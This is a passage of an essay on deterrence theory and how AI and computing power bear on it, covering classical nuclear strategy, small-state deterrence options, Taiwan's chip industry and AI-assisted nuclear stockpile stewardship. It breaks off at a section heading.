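# Deterrence, signalling and crisis management with advanced AI and computing power

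## What deterrence requires, and where AI and computing enter

Deterrence is the practice of persuading a rival not to attack by shaping what it expects to happen if it does. Rulers have always done it, but the theory dates mostly from the two decades after 1945, when a small group of American academics and analysts tried to work out what use nuclear weapons had if firing them would be disastrous. They wrote about bombers, missiles and Berlin, but people who write about cyber attacks or artificial intelligence (AI) today still draw on their reasoning and vocabulary.

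Deterrence theory matters most to states that cannot overpower their rivals. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling pointed out that a country with enough force can take what it wants and keep what it has, whatever its enemy would prefer. Writers on AI use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead so extreme that its holder can impose its will on rivals without fear of retaliation. A state with anything less has to influence its rival's choices, which Schelling saw as a form of bargaining, often a very ugly one.

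### The terms, and one example

Suppose a small state owns an island with a good harbour, and a larger neighbour wants it. The neighbour would probably win a war, so the small state needs the neighbour to decide not to start one.

A country can try to deter a neighbour from landing troops by mining the approaches and putting missiles on the cliffs, so that the neighbour expects a landing to fail. This is deterrence by denial. It could instead leave the beaches almost empty and threaten to wreck the neighbour's ports if its troops come ashore, which is deterrence by punishment. The political scientist Glenn Snyder gave the distinction its standard form in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), and Yamashita still uses it to analyse the alliance's choices in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*. The distinction matters most when deterrence fails, because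 mines can still sink the invading ships but wrecking the neighbour's ports would not stop the landing. Schelling remarked of the American threat to destroy Soviet society that a hundred million deaths would be "useless in stopping the Soviet attack".

If the neighbour's troops already hold the island, getting them to leave is compellence, Schelling's word for using threats to make a rival do something or stop something it has begun. In *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the same book, Schelling explained why this is usually harder than deterrence. A state that deters can make its threat and wait indefinitely for the rival to move first, while a state that compels must itself move first, set a deadline and keep up the pressure until the rival acts. Its demand is also vaguer. "Stay off the island" is clear, but "withdraw" leaves open how far, by when, and what the small state will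 ask for next. Schelling added that stopping a nuisance already under way, such as harassment or electronic disturbance, is much like compellence. A government that says it wants to deter daily intrusions into its networks is therefore often trying to compel the intruders to stop.

Resolve is how much a state would bear rather than give way. Credibility is the degree to which a rival believes that the state will carry out a threat or a promise. A state may have strong resolve but little credibility. Schelling wrote that nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. A commitment to defend a remote island with few inhabitants is closer to the French case, because it is easier to doubt.

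A line of arithmetic holds most of this together. Let G be what the island is worth to the neighbour and q the chance it sees of taking it. Let C be the harm that the small state threatens, and p the chance the neighbour sees of suffering it. Finally, let S be what the neighbour expects if it stays at home. Leaving aside the ordinary costs of fighting, deterrence holds when

qG − pC < S.

With G = 10, q = 0.9, C = 100 and S = 0, an attack is worth 9 − 100p, so the neighbour does not attack if it thinks the chance of suffering the harm is above 9 per cent. Denial lowers q, while punishment works through p and C. People making threats tend to forget S. All five quantities are the neighbour's own estimates, and it can get them wrong. In this literature, misperception means a wrong belief about a rival's aims, abilities or likely response.

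### What the nuclear theorists concluded

A state can deter without being the stronger side, provided that it can hit back. Bernard Brodie argued this in *Implications for Military Policy* (1946), within a year of Hiroshima. An aggressor that suffered atomic retaliation would endure more destruction than any defeated nation in history, so even victory would not be worth it. Which side had more bombs would make relatively little difference. A good chance of retaliation would be enough to deter an aggressor, and so would the aggressor's belief that there was a good chance. Brodie wrote that "the prediction is more important than the fact," which the 9 per cent above illustrates.

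Schelling explained why superiority matters so little in deterrence. Opposing armies can offset each other, but hurting the enemy does not reduce the harm one's own side suffers. In his reading, the West stayed out of Hungary in 1956 because the Soviet Union was strong enough, and likely enough to fight, to make Hungary not worth the risk, regardless of which side would have come off worse.

Brodie's proviso about hitting back proved to matter most, because deterrence depends on the force that would survive the enemy's best first strike. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958), an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, disputed the belief that deterrence is automatic once both sides have the bomb. A journalist had written that it would be folly for the Soviet Union, even with ten thousand missiles, to attack a country that had ten hydrogen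 bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that each bomber would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack on it, even if the ten stood in strong shelters at ten separate bases.

Wohlstetter counted six hurdles for such a force. It has to:

- operate safely and affordably in peacetime;
- survive the attack;
- get a decision to retaliate made and communicated;
- reach enemy territory;
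- penetrate the defences there;
- destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated.

The attacker can study all six and target the weakest. If the small state keeps the ships that threaten its neighbour's ports in a single harbour, the neighbour could destroy them in its opening attack, leaving the state unable to carry out its threat.

Vulnerable forces also make a crisis more dangerous for everyone in it. Suppose two fleets lie in exposed harbours, and whichever sails first will sink the other. Neither government wants a war, but each knows that the other also sees the advantage of moving first. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two perfectly rational players could end up fighting for this reason alone, with each one's fear of the other's fear multiplying the danger. Crisis stability means that neither side would gain by striking first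 during a crisis. It depends on hardware and time. A government whose forces can survive an attack can wait for better information, but one whose forces cannot, or that has only minutes of warning, may have to act on unconfirmed reports.

Deterrence also requires that the threat be believed. Daniel Ellsberg, in his 1959 lecture *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, observed that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out usually hurts the threatener too. Once the island has fallen, bombarding the neighbour's ports recovers nothing and invites retaliation. Schelling's answer was to make backing down worse for the threatener than carrying out the threat. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (James Fearon, 1994) formally models one version of this. Leaders choose at each moment whether to attack, escalate or back down, and a leader who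 backs down incurs "audience costs" that grow as the public confrontation continues. These costs let each side learn the other's true preferences. They are one kind of costly signal, a statement or act whose consequences would deter an insincere sender. Scholars dispute how often publics punish leaders who back down.

A more drastic way to make a threat believable is to give up some control over whether to carry it out. Schelling called this the old business of burning bridges. An army that cannot retreat will fight, and its enemy knows it. His modern example was Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader on Taiwan, who moved a large part of his best troops to Quemoy, an island just off the Communist-held mainland. Evacuating them under fire would have been extremely difficult, so they would have had to resist an attack, and the United States would probably have had to help them. Schelling wrote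 in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he first had the general idea as a graduate student, while reading reviews of a famous book on game theory.

Schelling recommended automatic responses only within limits. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically". Schelling accepted that such displays can work, but he doubted that a rich and responsible government should rely on them for its credibility. He preferred a persuasive sequence of threatened responses. Another drawback is that nobody can call off an automatic response if the alarm was false.

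So far we have assumed that the neighbour is greedy rather than frightened. In the classic account of this difference, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that threats that restrain a greedy state can provoke a frightened one, because it mistakes its rival's defensive preparations for preparations to attack. Schelling had noticed the same mechanism in surprise attacks, where an enemy who expects to be attacked anyway has more reason to strike, and to strike quickly.

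This can defeat even a perfectly credible threat. If the neighbour expects to lose 5 by waiting, S is −5, and deterrence needs p above 14 per cent instead of 9. Suppose the neighbour takes the missiles on the cliffs as a sign that something worse is coming, and S drops to −15. The small state then needs p above 24 per cent, and its missiles may well have raised p by less than they raised the threshold. This is why Schelling insisted that every threat needs a matching assurance. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the other person also believes that stopping will keep him safe. The fear that waiting will make things worse is also the usual motive for preventive war, which a state starts now because it expects the balance to deteriorate later.

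### What the theory takes for granted

All these arguments assume two governments that weigh costs, understand each other's signals and have time to think. The theorists knew this was an idealisation. Schelling described Western diplomats trying to warn Mohammad Mossadegh, Iran's prime minister in the early 1950s, without knowing whether he took in what they said. Schelling concluded that a threat cannot work on someone who cannot hear it, understand it or control himself.

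Weighing costs does not guarantee peace, either. In *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, James Johnson (2020) lists reasons rational leaders can still choose a losing war, including misjudging a rival, lacking information, running short of time, and fearing what the rival will do later. Signals can also be misread. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Erica Lonergan (2025) cites Dima Adamsky's work on national styles of strategy. Americans tend to think deterrence has failed once someone uses force, whereas Russian strategists think it continues during a conflict. Moscow could intend a limited strike as a warning, and Washington could take it as the start of a war.

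Herman Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965) illustrates the need for time. It describes the path from a political dispute to all-out nuclear war as a ladder of forty-four rungs. This image is reassuring because people can stop partway up a ladder, but it is much less reassuring if the climb takes minutes or if one side does not notice that it has passed a rung.

### Where AI and computing come in

AI and the computing power behind it matter for deterrence as tools that governments use to analyse and make decisions, as capabilities that rivals have to estimate, and as physical assets that someone can attack.

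As tools, AI and computing affect how well a government knows its rival. Schelling held that anyone who wants to exploit a threat must know "what an adversary treasures and what scares him", and in the island example that means estimating G and S from the outside. Lonergan lists intelligence analysis, scenario modelling and testing plans against a simulated opponent among the present and near-term military uses of AI. She argues that better inferences about a rival's intentions should help deterrence if the algorithms are reliable and the data are not badly skewed. Those conditions are demanding, and RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) reported that many experts worried about an adversary hacking even a very capable system, poisoning its training data or manipulating its inputs. Researchers have also begun to replace leaders in simulated crises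 with language models, which are AI systems such as Claude, GPT and Gemini that read and write text.

AI capabilities are hard to observe. The neighbour can photograph mines and count ships, but it has no comparable way of measuring what the small state's AI can do. Brodie's dictum about prediction and fact therefore applies especially strongly, and RAND's experts thought that deterrence would have to reckon with AI's perceived capabilities "whether they exist or not". Alex Wilner, Casey Babb and Jessica Davis (2021) interviewed dozens of officials and specialists for *Four Things to Consider on the Future of AI-enabled Deterrence* and found a dilemma that nuclear weapons had not posed in the same way. A state that wants its AI to deter must show it, but showing it teaches the rival how to get round it. Joe Burton, one of the interviewees, said that Cold War deterrence worked "because we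 knew what a nuclear explosion looked like". When European authorities used AI to intercept people-smugglers in the Mediterranean, the smugglers began sending out false mobile-phone data to mislead the system.

Secrecy of this sort can lead the neighbour to underestimate the small state's systems, in which case they do not deter it. It can also lead the neighbour to overestimate them and perhaps conclude that its own position is about to collapse, which lowers S.

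AI systems depend on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run them. Lonergan suggests that a state might influence a rival's AI programme by credibly holding these at risk. The state making the threat is exposed in the same way. A small state that runs its harbour defences from one data centre has the problem Wohlstetter saw in bombers on an open airfield, and its neighbour will look for that building first. Private companies develop most advanced AI and may not share their governments' aims. Unlike Brodie's general, who commanded his own bombers, a defence ministry that relies on a commercial model needs the cooperation of the firm that runs it.

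### Whether the old theory still holds

Johnson's 2020 article, an early work on the subject, concluded that AI and autonomous weapons had made existing theories of deterrence out of date, and that bringing intelligent machines into nuclear forces would be fundamentally destabilising. Johnson's summary for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, explains why. AI could make it faster and cheaper to find the submarines and mobile missiles on which retaliation depends, and even the belief that it could would unsettle their owners. Cyber attacks that use AI could corrupt the systems that carry warnings and orders. A machine built to seize tactical advantage might misclassify a rival's attempt to de-escalate as the prelude to an attack, and commanders might trust the machine too much.

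For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong, Yurchak, Button and colleagues (2020) ran a wargame at RAND, a structured exercise in which players take opposing sides, and gave the players AI and autonomous weapons. The speed of those weapons caused unintended escalation. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve and commitment. Wong and colleagues suggested that crewed weapons may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that a rival wants to stop. According to Johnson's account of the results, the risk of escalation was generally lower where people made most of the decisions, partly because they took longer to make them.

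The evidence for such a large conclusion is thin. RAND's study was exploratory and drew on one wargame, and Johnson himself called the whole discussion "largely a theoretical and speculative endeavour". More fundamentally, classical theory already predicts most of the dangers Johnson describes. Submarines that can no longer hide pose the same problem as Wohlstetter's vulnerable bombers. Automated retaliation, which Johnson thinks some states may adopt to frighten their rivals, has a precedent in Khrushchev's rockets. If AI changes p, C and S in these ways, governments have reason to worry, and they can use the classical theory to identify the dangers.

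Deterrence theory is harder to apply when a machine makes the choice, because there is nobody to frighten. Schelling made this point in 1966, in a passage about drivers who bluff one another at crossroads: "The threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle." A state facing an autonomous weapon can still threaten the people who set its goals and decide when to release it, but the threat has to reach them before the release, and they may not be able to act on it once the weapon is moving.

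Lonergan's November 2025 essay is the fullest reply to the claim that AI transforms deterrence. She argues that AI will have no uniform effect, because "military AI" and "deterrence" each cover several things. Like the political scientist Michael Horowitz, whose comparison she borrows, she treats AI as closer to electricity than to the atomic bomb, because it is a general-purpose technology that works through other capabilities. In her account, autonomy and speed can each both strengthen and weaken deterrence. Autonomy may make a threat more credible if the rival can be shown that the system is autonomous, but it may also weaken the assurance that complying will prevent the threatened action, because the rival cannot be sure that anyone is able to call the machine off.

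Lonergan also notes that confident forecasts differ widely. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect that the approach of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could tempt a great power into a disarming strike. Edward Geist expects AI to be so useful for deception that it increases uncertainty in war and leaves nuclear deterrence intact. Lonergan doubts that threats could stop a rival from developing superintelligence, because no one can say clearly what would count as crossing the line. She thinks it is more promising to try to deter specific military uses of AI in specific situations.

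The little experimental evidence available tends to support her. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, ran crisis games as a randomised trial, varying how far a rival great power had adopted AI. *Algorithmic Stability*, its account of the games, reports no observable effect on the players' strategies. They went on combining diplomacy, economic pressure and other instruments much as before. But the players were people reacting to an imagined rival's AI, so the games did not test a crisis in which the machines themselves act quickly, as in RAND's wargame.

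Lonergan confined her argument to AI as it existed when she wrote, though she expected many of her propositions to apply to later systems. She offered them for others to test, and that testing has not got far. Zachary Burdette and colleagues (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, still describe research on how AI will change fighting as in its early stages. One of their four competitions is between hiding and finding. Much of Johnson's case depends on it, because if finding wins, the forces that make retaliation possible are no longer safe.

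## Choosing a way to deter without decisive military advantage

A government planning its defences today cannot wait for researchers to settle whether finding will beat hiding. It has to choose a way to deter with what it has, and it can start from the attacker's calculation. A simpler version of the earlier arithmetic is enough for comparing the options. Let p now be the attacker's believed chance of success, G what it would gain, and C everything it expects the attack to cost, from lost ships to retaliation. It attacks if

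pG − C > S,

where S is still the value it puts on leaving things as they are.

Suppose that for the large neighbour in the island example G = 100, C = 40 and S = 0. If it believes it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, it values an attack at 60 − 40 = 20, and it attacks. The small state then spends two years laying mines and dispersing missiles, which cuts the true chance to 35 per cent. An attack would now lose the neighbour 5, but if its planners still believe the chance is 60 per cent, they will recommend attacking. The small state's defences may win the war, but they will not have deterred the attack. Andrea Malji's *Deterrence Under Pressure in the Indo-Pacific* defines deterrence as capability times credibility times communication. Nobody can measure those quantities, so the formula is only a reminder, but multiplying them is the right idea because even a strong defence has no deterrent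 effect if the rival doesn't know about it.

The small state could reduce the payoff from 20 to zero by lowering p to 0.4, raising C to 60, cutting G to about 67, or making peace worth 20 to its neighbour. Denial lowers p, and punishment raises C. An ally can help with both by adding its own forces and threats. The small state can also make its neighbour depend on something that a war would destroy, which raises C and also lowers G if that thing was part of the prize.

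### Denial

Small states rarely have the money to stop a great power at the border, so many have planned to make occupation miserable for the invader instead, as Erick Javier (2023) describes in *Alternative Options to Strengthen Small State Deterrence*. Eastern European states and their partners have developed a Resistance Operating Concept for organised guerrilla war after an invasion, and its supporters have urged Taiwan to adopt similar plans. Insurgents wore out great powers in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but Javier, a Philippine defence analyst, doubts that the prospect of insurgency deters invasion, because great powers that had decided to invade have gone ahead regardless.

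The arithmetic suggests why. A guerrilla war after the conquest hardly changes the chance of taking the territory. It raises the attacker's cost, C, so it is a kind of punishment. Karl Mueller, whose classification Javier cites, calls it "punitive resistance". An authoritarian government that controls the news may be able to bear such costs for a long time. It can also decide to take less. Suppose the neighbour seizes only the harbour, worth 30, with a 90 per cent chance of success and a cost of 10. Its expected gain is 17, compared with an expected loss of 5 from invading the whole island. Javier interprets Russia's shifting aims in Ukraine this way and notes that limited land grabs have been common since 1945.

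Some defenders could not bear a long resistance. Singapore once described itself as a poisoned shrimp, which a bigger fish could swallow but would regret. It is now so densely built that fighting in its streets would ruin it, and it has developed a force meant to win quickly.

Javier would prefer small states to buy longer-range weapons. Shoulder-fired missiles and backpack drones work well against a nearby enemy but are poorly suited to retaking land. When Ukraine retook territory from Russia in September 2022, it had rockets with a range of 92 kilometres and anti-radar missiles with a range of 150 kilometres, neither of which it had when Russia invaded that February. Javier suggests that a stronger conventional army might have deterred the invasion, but Moscow seems to have badly underrated the army Ukraine did have and might have underrated a better one as well.

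AI could lower p in several ways, most obviously through surveillance. Quick victories often depend on surprise, and software that sorts satellite images, radio traffic and shipping records could reveal an invasion force while it is still gathering. The defender could then call up reserves and lay mines. Early warning deters only if the defender acts on it and the attacker expects the defender to do so. In the winter of 2021–22 the United States watched the Russian army assemble and published much of what it saw, but Russia still invaded Ukraine.

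Cheap autonomous weapons may matter more, because a thousand small drones in sheds and lorries are harder to destroy in a first strike than the few bombers on a known airfield that worried Wohlstetter. Charlie Campbell (2026) reports in *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* that Taiwan is betting on drone swarms as well as chips to deter Beijing, but faces political and commercial obstacles. The attacker can buy drones too, and China's drone industry is far larger than Taiwan's. The defender also faces the dilemma that Wilner and colleagues found, because showing the swarm to deter a rival also gives that rival a chance to work on jamming it.

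Faster repair receives less attention. In *Architecture of Denial*, a chapter on American strategy in the Pacific, Shyam Tekwani and Saumya Sampath argue that a forward unit stops deterring if nobody can resupply, repair or reinforce it quickly. If engineers can reopen a bombed runway in a day instead of a week, the attacker gains much less from bombing it. Tekwani and Sampath list autonomous resupply and dispersed maintenance among the things the American military is trying. AI could also help to predict which parts will fail and decide where to store spares. The chapter offers no evidence yet that any of this has changed a rival's mind. The ability to repair quickly is also harder to display than a missile, so a rival may leave it out of its estimate of p.

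### Punishment and alliance

If a state threatens to inflict harm worth 100 and its rival thinks there is a 20 per cent chance it will do so, the threat adds 20 to C, which is just enough in the example. South Korea has a conventional version of this threat, the Korean Massive Punishment and Retaliation plan, and a separate plan to destroy North Korean missiles before launch. Javier links both plans to doubts about whether the United States would retaliate on South Korea's behalf.

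AI and computing make punishment cheaper and give it new targets. Long-range drones cost a fraction of what bombers do. Data centres are large, expensive and fixed in place, and attackers have already struck some in the Gulf. But better weapons increase the harm threatened without raising the 20 per cent much, because the neighbour can still hit back harder.

Allies can supply what a small state lacks, and Malji argues that even the United States cannot carry out denial in the Pacific alone. Bases on allied territory spread forces out, so a first strike destroys fewer of them, and shorten the distance help has to travel. Allies can also pool satellite data and computing. But an ally with less at stake may not come, as Schelling's French acquaintances had noticed. Javier points out that British and American support failed to deter Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022. However, no treaty obliged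 anyone to fight for Ukraine, so the invasion is better evidence about arms and warnings than about formal alliances.

The effect of a successful show of support can also wear off. The United States sent two aircraft carriers during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96. Malji credits them with steadying the situation, but they also gave Beijing a reason to speed up work on long-range weapons that now make it dangerous for carriers to come close. The carriers lowered p at the time but helped to raise it later.

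Tekwani and Sampath, who are enthusiasts for alliances, concede that they "do not substitute for power; they amplify and distribute it".

### Dependence, and the case of Taiwan's chips

The last option is to use trade to make war expensive. Taiwan is the hardest test, because so much of the world's computing power depends on factories that a hostile neighbour could reach with missiles. The idea is usually called the "silicon shield", a phrase Asia Times traces to a 2000 article by the journalist Craig Addison. He expected the United States to defend Taiwan's electronics industry much as it had driven Iraq out of Kuwait and away from the oil. Later writers added that China would hold back because its own economy needs the chips. ISDP's *The Silicon Shield Erosion* sets out both parts of the theory. The chips are supposed to commit Washington, which lowers p, and to restrain Beijing, which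 raises C.

The analyst Eyck Freymann told UALR Public Radio (2026) in May that Taiwan makes 90 per cent of the world's advanced semiconductors and 99 per cent of the Nvidia processors used to train the next generation of AI models. The market research firm TrendForce (2025) put Taiwan's share of a broader class of advanced capacity at 71 per cent in 2021. Competitors are catching up in the most advanced processes. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both had chips from their newest, 2-nanometre processes on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) was not due to follow until the third. Even so, *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) cites estimates that a major disruption in Taiwan could raise American prices for logic chips by more than half.

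#### Whether the chips restrain Beijing

*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that chip supply chains can deter an invasion, though it concedes that ordinary trade is a weak deterrent. Russia sold its oil and gas elsewhere after 2022, and Japan seized the oilfields of what is now Indonesia in the Second World War because it needed oil. An invader can pump oil from a captured well, but it cannot run a captured chip factory without foreign suppliers. TSMC's most advanced lines need Japanese chemicals, foreign design software and lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. If any of these suppliers withdraws, production stops. The paper therefore compares the supply chain to a testudo, the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together, rather than to a single shield.

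If they are right, China could not gain the world's best chip industry by seizing Taiwan, so the chips add little to G. China would also lose whatever chips it was buying from Taiwan.

Their evidence comes from *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), the academic study behind the essay. It compares international crises by the combination of conditions present in each to find which combinations were associated with escalation. Trade in goods whose production crosses many borders was generally associated with peace. The chip supply chain, which is central to the theory, is much harder to test this way because it is recent and no state has yet invaded a country that held a comparable place in such a chain.

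Others think that the chips make Taiwan a target. Aidan Powers-Riggs and Sam Bresnick (2025) point out in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that China could gain from a war without running the factories. American AI companies depend on them, so disabling them would slow the United States down. This benefit would raise the value of an attack more than an equal increase in the prize would, because China would get it even if the invasion failed. If the benefit is D, an attack is worth pG + D − C. In the example, strong defences had cut p to 0.35, which made the attack worth −5. With D = 10, it is worth 5. A blockade might secure much of D without a landing.

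Nobody knows how much D matters to Beijing. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves say that politics will remain the main factor, that China's leaders may think the talk of human-level AI is overblown, and that a weak economy and doubts about the army are reasons for caution. Sherry Hsiao goes further in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published in September 2026. She argues that the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance for Washington far more than for Beijing, which wanted the island long before anyone trained a language model on Taiwanese chips. She notes that Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having advanced chips made abroad, including by TSMC. A government planning a war to capture Taiwan's chip factories would probably not consider such a rule.

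The same proposal would weaken deterrence by dependence, though, because a country that has stopped buying Taiwanese chips has less to lose if their supply is cut off.

American export controls have pushed in this direction for years. Suppose that losing Taiwan's chips would add 20 to the cost of an attack, enough to deter it at p = 0.6. If controls have cut off three-quarters of the supply, China has already suffered that part of the loss, so an attack would cost it only another 5 and would be worth 15 again. The controls may also lower S, if Chinese leaders conclude that they are falling behind for good. Pham and Scholten cite Dale Copeland's theory that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect trade to continue.

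Pham and Scholten acknowledge that governments have other reasons to restrict chips, above all to keep them out of a rival's weapons, and that the trade-off depends on when a war is most likely. If the danger is concentrated in the next few years, a technological lead now may be worth more than restraint later. If it is spread over decades, they think broad controls are a mistake and would keep only narrow ones, with published conditions for lifting them. Washington has done something in between. It eased licensing for Nvidia's H200 processor in January 2026 and has since cleared sales to about ten Chinese companies. China still needs foreign chipmaking equipment, and according to the assessments that Pham and Scholten cite, it will not have a working rival to ASML's best machines before 2030.

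#### Whether the chips commit Washington

Here the trend runs against Taiwan. On 4 December 2026 TSMC said that it would invest another $100 billion in the United States, on top of $265 billion already promised, as Maria Deutscher (2026) reported in *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*. The company was breaking ground on its fifth Arizona factory, on a site that is due to have twelve. TrendForce's forecasts have moved the same way:

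| TrendForce forecast for 2030 | Taiwan's share of advanced capacity | US share of advanced capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Published March 2025 | 58% | 22% |
| Reported December 2025 | about 55% | about 28% |

The second row comes from SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025). TSMC has now pledged $365 billion, $200 billion of it after both forecasts were made, so the American share may well end up higher.

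Taiwan would still be the largest producer on these figures, and a factory in Arizona does not by itself end anyone's dependence on Taiwan. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick explained in 2025 that chips made there still had to go back to Taiwan for advanced packaging, the step that joins several pieces of silicon into one processor. At least two of the twelve planned Arizona plants will do packaging, but they thought real independence unlikely before 2030. Moving the factories eventually removes the temptation to hurt American AI by cutting off Taiwan, but until then, if China wants to do this, it has a reason to act soon, because a cutoff will do less harm later.

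Pham and Scholten worry about an America that makes every part of the chain at home and no longer needs Taiwan. They do not object to the Arizona plants, which spread the risk while leaving the rest of the chain among several allies. But America might not fight even if it still depended on Taiwan's chips. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, argues that losing the chips would hurt the United States far less than a great-power war would. It adds that Beijing might accept enormous economic losses if it thought it would otherwise lose the chance of unification. In his comparison with oil, Freymann recalls that when Iran took a fifth of the world's supply offline, the threat of recession caused a bitter backlash in American politics. Voters facing a chip shortage might demand that Washington rescue Taiwan, but they might instead demand a quick settlement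 on whatever terms Beijing offered.

Chips therefore probably raise C and lower p, but nobody knows by how much, and government policy on both sides is shrinking these effects. They could tip a close decision, but it is hard to believe that they would stop a Chinese leadership that expected to take the island in a week.

### How much force the other means still need

Researchers on conventional deterrence worry most about that last case. In *Conventional Deterrence* (1983), John Mearsheimer studied decisions to go to war and concluded that attackers hold back when they expect a long war of attrition and attack when they see a way to win fast. German generals resisted Hitler's wish to attack France in the autumn of 1939, when the plan was likely to lead to a war of attrition. By May 1940 they had a plan to break through the Ardennes, and their estimate of p had changed much more than the armies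 had. Paul Huth's statistical work in the 1980s on states protecting their allies likewise found that forces able to reach the fight quickly mattered more than total strength.

A small state therefore needs its local forces to rule out a quick win. As a rough illustration, if the neighbour in the example is 95 per cent sure of success, the expected cost of attacking must reach 95 to deter it. Fighting accounts for 40, so allies, sanctions and lost trade would have to add 55. If mines, missiles and drones reduce the neighbour's confidence to 60 per cent, the other costs need to come to only 20. The small state would probably still lose a war, but it would deter its neighbour, provided the neighbour knew about these weapons.

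David Feith, a former US National Security Council official, gave Taiwan much the same advice in June 2026. *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (Fan, 2026) reports that he called the island's role in the AI supply chain irreplaceable for the foreseeable future, but said it would be concerning if Taiwan underinvested in asymmetric defence, the cheaper weapons that suit a weaker side.

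Local force matters even more in small disputes. The Philippines worries less about a landing in Manila than about losing reefs and fishing grounds one at a time. No one will halt the chip trade over a reef, and an ally will hesitate to risk a war for it. Missiles are not much use either, because the Philippines would have to fire first. Javier argues that a state has to keep ships in the disputed waters, but ships are the hardest thing for poor maritime states to afford.

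## Modelling rivals and crises with simulation and forecasting

Governments increasingly use computers to simulate weapons, forecast crises and play out imaginary wars. How far they can trust the results depends on what they are modelling. A warhead obeys known physics, and engineers can check a model of it in a laboratory. Political violence follows only rough patterns, which forecasters have to find in past events. They have the least evidence for predicting what one government will do in one crisis. Computers can therefore help most with estimating the harm a state is able to threaten, less with an attacker's chance of success, and least with G and S, the values the rival puts on winning and on not attacking.

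### Stockpile stewardship

The clearest case of computing that sustains a deterrent is stockpile stewardship, the American programme for keeping nuclear warheads reliable without exploding any. The United States conducted the last of its 1,054 nuclear tests in September 1992, as Losey (2025) recounts in *Experts*, and President George H. W. Bush then suspended testing. According to the Department of Energy (2017), Congress set up the programme in the defence act for fiscal year 1994, and in August 1995 President Bill Clinton announced that he would negotiate a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. Physics Today's *The big science of stockpile stewardship* describes validated simulation as the weapons laboratories' new basis for confidence in the warheads.

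Simulations of nuclear weapons still depend on data from old nuclear tests. Scientists write a program that calculates how high explosives compress a warhead's plutonium and how the nuclear reaction develops. They use it to simulate a device that exploded decades ago, compare the results with the recorded measurements and adjust the program. Then they check it against tests they did not use for the adjustment. If those results match too, they have some reason to trust the program on a warhead now in storage. They also inspect stored warheads for ageing and include the changes in the simulation to see whether the weapon would still work.

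Rombach (2026) argues in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* that an underground nuclear test mainly showed that a weapon worked, whereas newer methods, such as laboratory experiments, can show why. Rombach counts 34 American subcritical tests since 1992, which compress real plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction and release fission energy equal to about a tenth of a milligram of TNT. The National Ignition Facility in California fires lasers at fusion fuel to reach the temperatures and pressures of a nuclear explosion on a tiny scale.

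The main computer is El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory that moved it to classified work in September 2025. It has a theoretical peak of 2.79 quintillion calculations a second and reaches about 1.8 quintillion on the standard benchmark. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports that in one day it can run 3,000 ordinary three-dimensional weapons problems, or 170 at high resolution. Scientists need so many runs because they do not know every input exactly and must check whether the warhead works across the inputs' margins of error. In fiscal year 2025 Livermore completed its thirtieth annual stockpile assessment, in which it and Los Alamos, the other design laboratory, reviewed each other's weapons.

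The US nuclear weapons laboratories have adopted AI quickly. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that it was running OpenAI's o3 model on Venado, a classified computer that all three laboratories share, for work that includes studying how plutonium ages. In November President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to combine the government's supercomputers with AI. Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* found that seven of the mission's first 26 challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security. One is to search the records of old experiments, some of which survive only as handwritten notes or photographic film.

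The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratories, has also used AI in design. In May 2026 its scientists twice dropped a test vehicle called Aires Tide from 32,000 feet over Utah. NNSA (2026) says that AI, supercomputers and 3D printing made the vehicle seven times faster to develop and 15 times cheaper than with traditional manufacturing. Two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision, should be in full use at Los Alamos in 2027 and 2028, and NNSA (2026) intends them to run both simulations and AI agents. None of this replaces the test data, and an AI system that learns from the simulations inherits their errors.

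Such errors matter most when a design differs from any that has been detonated. The W87-1 is the first modern American warhead made entirely of new parts, and Livermore plans to certify it without a nuclear test. The Heritage Foundation's *The Necessity of Testing Our Nuclear Weapons* compares this kind of certification to driving a Cadillac from New York to Los Angeles without first taking it round town. Rombach replies that no current problem with the weapons urgently requires an underground test, and that the remaining uncertainties mostly concern secondary effects such as electromagnetic pulses and fires.

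#### Whether rivals treat the confidence as a signal

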